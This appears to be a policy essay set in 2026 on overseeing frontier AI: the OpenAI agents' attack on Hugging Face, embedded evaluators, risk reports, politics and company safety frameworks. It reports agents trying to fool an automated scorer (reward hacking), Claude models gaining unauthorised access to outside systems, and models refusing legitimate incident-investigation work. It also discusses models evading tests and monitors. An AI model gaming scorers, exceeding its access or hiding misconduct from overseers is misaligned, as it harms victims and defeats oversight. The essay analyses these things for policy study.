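Victims may not catch the next case. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team, and most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed, which left a lot of evidence. A school or small hospital might have noticed nothing. An agent that quietly sabotaged research inside its own developer would have no outside victim to report it.

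Even Hugging Face had trouble investigating. It tried to use Anthropic's models, but safety restrictions meant to stop attackers made them refuse much of the work. The refusals slowed the investigation and led the team to switch to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Outside analysis by METR and Redwood changed the public understanding of the agents' motive, which news reports had described as stealing the answers to a test. The two groups read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and found that the agents could already produce the answers. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it into accepting their solutions as legitimate. This motive is more worrying because an agent that goes to such lengths to fool a scorer might do the same to a monitor.

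However, OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at 7 to 13 July. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of the build-up since May and of the company's response. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) wanted to know in particular what happened after the victim repelled the intrusion and before OpenAI discovered it.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

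Regulators and rival companies can learn what to look for from an incident report, but somebody in the company first has to find the incident. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests had found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to give METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January, about seven months earlier.

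Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. People alone could not search on that scale, so this is a real advance in detection, but it relies on one Claude model to assess the conduct of others. In all four incidents, an outside partner's faulty setup meant the models were wrongly told they were in a simulation without internet access.

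Companies decide much of what such reports contain, except where the law sets requirements. OpenAI's August report omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A lawsuit may force a company to disclose evidence that it left out of a voluntary report.

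Employees can reveal things that no test measures, such as a warning that managers ignored, and they know about unreleased models. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for its major launches, resigned in autumn 2026 and said publicly that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson worried more about culture and fairly ordinary harms than about human extinction. Testimony like this can show that a company is careless without showing that any particular model is dangerous.

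Whistleblowers also cannot report what nobody in the company has noticed. Before the weekend of 18 July, OpenAI's staff apparently did not know that their agents had attacked anyone. Employees who do know something risk their jobs by speaking up. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, colleagues may now hesitate to talk to an evaluator.

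### Government testing institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models for their governments. They can combine technical skill with knowledge of national security and take findings straight to officials. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's staff at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then found a way to exploit them that worked about half the time.

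These tests take place under voluntary agreements. AISI found a general way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final version, and that OpenAI had no duty to listen to AISI. AISI at least knew that a release was coming. When a company builds a model only for its own use, there is no release date to prompt a test, and government testers may never hear of the model.

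METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed a period of company activity instead of a single product, which suits internal models better because risk can grow between launches as staff give agents more access. But METR needed each company's cooperation.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. The company argued that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that its checks were very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. It also expected its safeguards to limit the harm from lesser kinds of misalignment.

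In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, without the wider access that Anthropic has since given METR. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented but kept its conclusions.

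The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

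Good test results may be poor evidence that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a safe model passes the company's checks 95% of the time. If the checks catch nine in ten dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 1%. If dangerous models can usually tell when they are being tested, and the checks catch only one in five, a pass lowers it only to about 9%. The company sees the same result in both cases, so it can't interpret a pass without knowing how often its checks miss dangerous models. That rate is hard to measure when nobody has a confirmed example of a capable model hiding its aims.

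Reassurance based on models' limited capabilities also goes out of date quickly. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

### Two arrangements for embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who get much the same access to an AI company as its employees. In September 2026 Amodei promised to admit them to Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The terms differ considerably.

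| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic, which has given its highest level of access only to METR | OpenAI, which selected Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scale | Six METR staff, with a pledge of continuing access | Short pilots, such as six Apollo staff for four months and a six-week project by Transluce |
| Access | Office space, company computers and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data or legal advice, and usually no details of model architecture | Material that suits an agreed question; no access to the staff's Slack messages and limits on whom assessors may talk to |
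| Publication and delay | METR needs no approval and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may say publicly whether the cuts were justified | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, though not merely because it is unfavourable; Apollo may explain how cuts affect its conclusions |

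Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels. At the lowest, an organisation such as SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

One of OpenAI's conditions, which could matter a great deal in a dispute, is that Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so publicly. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. Von Arx argued that employees are the people who can tell an evaluator what it is missing.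 OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

OpenAI also limited the questions the evaluators would study. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment and wanted to analyse internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as an example. The first assessment instead covers a single large training run. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

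### The comparison with bank and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic likens its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, although it admits that the parallel is imperfect. Banks and AI companies both know their own risks better than outsiders do. But bank examiners work for the government, have a legal right to inspect the bank's records, and cannot be dismissed by the bank. Their agencies can also order the bank to change its practices. METR has none of these powers, but it is freer to publish its findings, since bank examiners keep most of theirs confidential.

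Regulators with the legal power to act may still fail to use it. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the US Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

Nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency get their right of entry from agreements between states and the agency. They can also weigh uranium and plutonium and detect the radiation they give off. An AI evaluator has no instrument that measures misalignment and has to infer it from behaviour, so access to records and staff matters even more. A state can still throw inspectors out, as North Korea did in 2002, but everyone then knows that something is wrong. If Anthropic expelled METR, that would probably be a warning too, but a gradual narrowing of the evaluators' questions would be much harder to notice.

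### Whether evaluators who need permission can provide oversight

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges contends that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also argues that any authority METR has lasts only as long as Anthropic wants, and that it has too few people. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, likewise thinks that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, because just reading its internal documents would take up most of their time.

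Needing companies' permission threatens evaluators' independence more than their funding does. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the evaluator METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic also requires that evaluators hold no shares in it. But METR still needs the companies to grant it access, and an evaluator that wants access again has a reason to soften its criticism.

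The evaluators' findings so far count in their favour. After 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR was able to tell the public about models unknown outside the company and that the pace of progress had doubled. The fourth Claude incident came to light because staff were preparing records for METR. At OpenAI, two visitors found weaknesses in a monitoring system within three weeks. Government testers working under voluntary agreements could not even check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. Turning the evaluators away because they lack legal authority would leave the public with less information without creating a regulator.

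Outsiders still have to take a lot on trust. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic removed so much from METR's November report that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded the work was harder for others to check. He defended the cuts by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. That may well be true, but it means that findings about the fastest progress are likely to be the hardest to publish.

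The objection is therefore a strong reason not to rely on embedded evaluators, but a weak reason not to use them at all. METR agreed with Anthropic in both of its autumn reviews that the risk was low, so neither review showed how the company would treat an evaluator who called a valuable model too dangerous to use. METR could publish such a conclusion under its current terms, but it could not make Anthropic switch the model off.

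## Turning alarm into political will

Finding a dangerous AI system achieves little unless people with power then decide to restrain it and accept the resulting losses. In 2026 some of the loudest warnings came from the companies building the technology. Political scientists have long studied why some warnings lead to changes in the law and equally well-founded ones don't.

### How a warning becomes a decision

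In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three processes that mostly run separately. Officials start to regard some condition as a problem. Specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them. Politics shifts through elections, changes in public mood and pressure from organised groups. Major policy change becomes likely when the three coincide, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. These windows close quickly, so a proposal that hasn't been drafted beforehand will usually come too late.

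A sudden event can create the political will to act. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied what he called focusing events, which are rare, harmful events that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Congress had argued over liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. Birkland also found that events have little effect unless organised people make use of them. After earthquakes, a community of scientists and engineers pressed for safer buildings. No comparable group pressed for change after hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief.

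The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that the public tends to lose interest in a problem once it realises how much people would have to give up to solve it. Supporters of restraint on AI therefore need a coalition that is willing to make those sacrifices and that holds together after news coverage fades.

### Carlsmith on warning incidents

Before any serious AI incident had tested the idea, Carlsmith considered how alarm about AI might turn into political will. Weaker systems are worse at predicting when people will catch them and easier to stop, so the first misconduct should come while people can still deal with it. In response, companies might recall products, legislatures might pass laws, and a frightening enough failure might win support for bans that had seemed out of the question. Nuclear accidents helped shrink the US nuclear power industry, perhaps by more than was good for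 the country.

Carlsmith still thinks relying on such warnings is too optimistic, partly because recognising a problem doesn't solve it. Developers who penalise a model for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies they would detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which misconduct people would notice. Incidents could become rarer while the danger grows, and people might conclude they had fixed the problem. Even if everyone understood the danger, some developers might carry on because they thought the risk was small or the reward worth it, and more careful developers would feel pressure to keep up.

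Climate change is Carlsmith's main example of a warning that was not enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments discussed it at a high level from the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet emissions continued. AI incidents may be easier than heatwaves to trace to a culprit, which should help. But if AI improves very quickly, there may be only months between the first clear warning and a system that people cannot correct.

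### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The events of 2026 fit Kingdon's account of ready proposals quite well. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, it was the first frontier developer to do so explicitly. The idea was therefore already in circulation almost seven weeks later, when OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and the attack made the danger vivid.

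One week after OpenAI's admission on 21 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next day. They include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

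The signatories asked only that the US government back international work on the technology and institutions that would allow the world "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In the letter, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they say that society may need the option to buy time, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

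In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had asked for much more in a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. "Pacing the Frontier" had about a fortieth as many, but they included people who would have to carry out a slowdown and who are harder to dismiss as ignorant of the technology.

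Critics questioned the signatories' motives. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that the chief executives among them could simply stop. Others suspected large companies of seeking rules that would keep out smaller rivals, though nobody has proved this. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Sinofsky had fair reason to question the executives' sincerity, since signing committed them to nothing. His point doesn't show that the request was wrong, because a company that doubts the value of stopping alone could honestly want a way for everyone to slow down together.

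The incident changed what some powerful people were willing to say. Altman, until then a leading advocate of faster AI development, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had led OpenAI to pause its own training. He told reporters he had discussed the need to pace AI development with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. Other executives were unmoved. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the statement, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies talked too much about doom.

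Carlsmith's first doubt also fits what happened next. OpenAI shut down the prototype responsible for the attack, and *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the company rewrote its safety rules and strengthened its monitoring and security. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some development, then resumed once new safeguards were in place. These corrections were real and came within weeks, but better monitoring restrains a model's tendency to cheat without removing the cause. Nobody can yet test Carlsmith's prediction that incidents will become rarer as models learn what people notice.

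### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Public alarm peaked in September, although there had been no new disaster. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

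Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That is a personal judgement rather than a measurement, but his job is to prevent such an outcome.

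Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly supported it. The resignation may have affected the essay's timing and certainly enlarged its audience, but the reasons Amodei gave were AI's growing ability to build its successors and the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Coxon wrote, in posts translated by the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American developers more feasible. He did not think the world was on course to avoid a global race.

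Even legislators were asking AI companies to coordinate voluntarily. On 4 September, the legislators who led the drafting of three state laws on frontier AI safety urged developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in an open letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. Their appeal to the industry suggests that they didn't expect Congress to act in time.

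### President Trump's statements from September to November

Kingdon's third process, a change in political conditions, depended heavily on President Donald Trump. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins". He allowed that guardrails were possible but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

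The next day Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Yet that same day he told a technology conference by phone that "we have to be a little bit careful", while ruling out stopping an industry (CBN, *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax': President Trump Pushes Back Against AI Alarmism*). On 24 September, before meeting President Xi Jinping, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Within a week he had signed a voluntary accord with the leading companies.

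Trump's party did badly in the midterm elections on 3 November. In a television interview that weekend he said, "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) notes that he did not make clear what kind of safeguards he would accept. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails': Trump warns US must win AI race* reports that he was also ready to work on them with the Democrats.

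On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News organisations disagree about what he said next. News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports the word as "robust". The difference matters because a president who objects only to global rules could still sign a strict American law. Either way, he opposed anything that would stifle the technology.

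Trump's tone changed more than his position. He had mentioned being careful in September, and in November he still put the race with China first. His offer to negotiate was new, and it came just after his opponents had won an election. The timing fits a politician responding to pressure, and the offer might lead to a law if the pressure lasts. But it is weak evidence that the warnings had persuaded him.

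### What Americans told pollsters

Most Americans say they want more restraint. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describe a national poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) covers Georgia. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a national poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos.

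| Poll (2026) | People interviewed | Question, in substance | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24 to 28 September | 2,140 US adults; margin of error 2.9 points | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC, same poll | Same | How important is it for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important |
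| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 7 to 15 October | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia; margin of error 3.1 points | Should the government do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves? | Nearly 70% wanted more from government |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, October | US adults on a standing Ipsos panel | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos, same poll | Same | How great is the risk that the growth of AI leads to human extinction? | 33% high risk |

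Support for regulation crosses party lines. In Georgia, 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats wanted the government to do more. Nationally, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast. But these questions did not mention the cost of restraint, which Downs expected to wear down support. Someone who wants the government to keep AI under human control might still object to higher prices or a smaller pension.

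Voters also had no obvious party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Respondents disapproved of Trump's handling of AI by 67% to 31%. A politician could win support by taking up the issue, but may lose little by ignoring it if voters trust the opponent no more.

### How much voters cared

Voters can want AI regulated without basing their vote on it. Brent Buchanan, whose Republican polling firm Cygnal had surveyed voters, said after the midterms that AI ranked last among the issues that drove their vote, at 1%. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, adds that when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers.

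CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. This seems to contradict Buchanan's result, but the questions differ. A voter can call several issues major factors but can name only one as the most important, and CBS News noted that data centres were not the most crucial issue in the election. Data centres are also a different subject from AI. Georgians who opposed more data centres mainly cited the environment, nearby residents' quality of life, and water and electricity use.

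When a ballot question was only about data centres, voters didn't have to weigh the issue against the economy. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests. Birkland's work helps to explain why this opposition was so effective. People who live near a data centre know that it affects them, can meet in a town hall and can vote on a specific proposal. The Hugging Face attack, by contrast, harmed a few technology companies, and its most important lesson was about future systems. A loss of control over AI would harm everyone, and when a harm is that widespread, often no particular group organises against it.

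Local opposition could still slow AI by making it harder to build the data centres that frontier models need. But this would depend on where residents objected, not on whether the developer was careful or reckless. Legislators who want binding safety rules would have to turn a dislike of noise and electricity bills into support for inspecting AI models. They could appeal to a broader concern described by Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns. He said voters felt that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any one thing AI had done.

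### Money, the stock market and China

The companies have money to spend on politics, but they do not all want the same policies. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to back candidates who favoured light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. These figures are early commitments rather than election totals, and they do not measure the money's effect on votes. At least two candidates who made data centres central to their campaigns, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, won statewide races, but it was a very good year for Democrats.

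Access to politicians may matter as much as campaign money. Salon's *"Hoax": Trump dismisses AI concerns among bipartisan calls for regulation* (2026) noted that in the week of Trump's "hoax" posts, OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, was meeting members of Congress from both parties to discuss their worries about AI. Altman had met Trump at a party convention the week before. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, considers the risks overblown, and he and Trump agreed in the conference phone call that there was too much alarm. A politician who wants to do nothing can find a respected executive who agrees, even when several others are asking for rules.

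The stock market gives many more people a stake in rapid development. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the market is tied to AI, and a record third of American wealth depends on the same shares. If AI shares fell by a quarter and all others held their value, the whole market would fall by about 10%. Shares slipped in morning trading on 14 September as investors reacted to the prospect of a slowdown. A president who judges his success by share prices has an immediate reason to resist a slowdown, while the benefit of slowing down would be that a disaster did not happen.

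Fear of losing to China affects even people who accept that AI is dangerous, and it seems to influence leaders more than the public. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China a very or extremely important goal of AI policy, while about 80% said the same of human control. Presidents, unlike voters, have to explain military setbacks. As long as officials believe that restraint at home would give China the lead, public support may persuade them to regulate some uses of AI but not to slow its development.

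### Voluntary measures or delayed law

A pessimist could say that the alarm of 2026 produced mostly promises. The accord and the White House's system for reviewing new models were both voluntary, and Scribner noted in September that there was no mandatory national framework. The House of Representatives went home to campaign even though more than 100 Democrats urged its speaker to cancel the recess and write AI safeguards. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, concluded that Congress was unlikely to consider legislation before January 2027. The government could compel companies to act when it chose to. In June, before the Hugging Face attack, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and it did so without waiting for public opinion. The much larger alarm that followed did not quickly produce a general law.

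An optimist would answer that opinion moved faster than anyone had expected and that law always lags behind. A year earlier, few people would have predicted that the heads of rival AI companies would ask for a slowdown, or that a president who had called the danger a hoax would talk about guardrails eight weeks later. The bills before Congress also supplied the ready proposal that Kingdon thought essential. The evidence of rapid change is stronger for executives and politicians than for the public, because the polls above recorded opinion at one moment and did not track it from before the summer.

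Seventeen months passed between the Exxon Valdez spill and the law it prompted, and by early December 2026 fewer than five had passed since OpenAI's admission. The lack of a federal law so far is therefore weak evidence that there will never be one. Pessimists have a better argument, which is that a law may come too late. On the oil spill's timetable, it would arrive in December 2027, whereas Amodei feared that agents could take over the internet by September 2027 at the latest. Companies would also need time to comply, as tanker owners did after the spill, when they had until 2015 to retire the last of their single-hulled ships.

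The optimist's case also requires attention to last until the new Congress can act. Coxon's resignation renewed that attention seven weeks after OpenAI's admission, and the elections gave people another way to express their concern, but no one can produce such events whenever they are needed. Another serious incident would probably revive attention, but people who want restraint would then be relying on AI systems to keep misbehaving visibly, and Carlsmith expects more capable systems to stop doing that.

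## Whether a company will hold itself back

A company that has built a dangerous model can act before legislators do. Its executives usually learn of the danger first, and they can cancel a training run or postpone a release without anyone's permission. But the company bears most of the losses, in sales and perhaps its lead over competitors, while everyone shares the benefit. Leading AI companies have therefore tried to commit themselves to restraint before a valuable model is at stake, by publishing safety frameworks, giving safety teams a say over releases, and setting up boards and trusts with duties beyond profit.

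### Safety frameworks and who can change them

A safety framework lists dangerous abilities that a model might acquire and sets out what the company will do if that happens. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and promised not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready. OpenAI followed three months later with its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". In hacking, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

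Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for executives to persuade themselves later that a profitable model is safe enough. But the same executives interpret the test results and can rewrite the policy. At OpenAI, senior safety staff make a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. The 2025 version of OpenAI's policy also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky points out that his company, too, could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

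In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It will also delay a model that could cause a catastrophe, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to the policy as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The leading companies are within a few months of each other, so Anthropic may rarely have to delay a model under this policy.

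In return, Anthropic agreed to explain itself more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a public list of safety goals, which the company calls "no hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months. The August report that METR found far from adequate was one of these risk reports. In April, Anthropic also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers.

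A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, and Anthropic could foresee competition in 2023. These points weaken the reasonable argument that nobody should have believed a promise to stop unilaterally, and that a smaller promise is worth more if the company keeps it. A law can make a framework harder to abandon, though perhaps only formally. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's AI safety law and kept its own policy alongside it.

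Companies have kept their broader promises unevenly. In July 2023 seven of them made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing and protection of model weights, and nine more joined over the following year. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights well, but outsiders could not tell whether it had. An earlier review by Melissa Heikkilä in MIT Technology Review (2024) found progress on testing and on marking AI-generated content, but little on transparency or accountability.

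### OpenAI's safety teams

In most companies, a safety team applies the framework. The team can run tests, write warnings and recommend a delay, but managers decide whether to follow its advice, how much compute it gets and whether it continues to exist.

OpenAI has often reorganised such teams. In July 2023 it created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control systems more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team ten months later. In October 2024 it disbanded another team, which advised on readiness for highly capable AI. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company also disbanded a third, made up of seven people who promoted its stated mission of benefiting humanity.

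Reports conflict on whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had done so at the end of July, shortly after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for repeating the original claim and said the only change was that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had left that post. But The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and nobody disputed that the work had been divided among senior staff.

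The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Splitting the work could help, because specialists who work alongside the engineers can influence a model's design, while a central team's warnings are easy to ignore. But it could also leave nobody with a complete view of the risks and make it harder for outsiders to learn who approved a release despite a warning. OpenAI slowed a major model over hacking risks in early August, after the reorganisation, so it was still able to hold itself back.

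### Boards that can dismiss the chief executive

OpenAI's original structure gave its board more power over the chief executive than boards had at almost any other technology company. A nonprofit controlled the business, and the nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board and no legal way to reverse the decision.

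The decision to remove Altman lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who would follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Many of those employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2023), published before the outcome was known, described a battle between "ethical true believers" and people who wanted profit and progress. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board later concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. The crisis is therefore poor evidence of how employees would respond if a board stopped a dangerous model and explained why. It is better evidence that directors with complete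 legal authority can still lose to employees and an investor who can rebuild the company elsewhere.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the directors of the new for-profit company, and its safety committee kept the power to halt a release.

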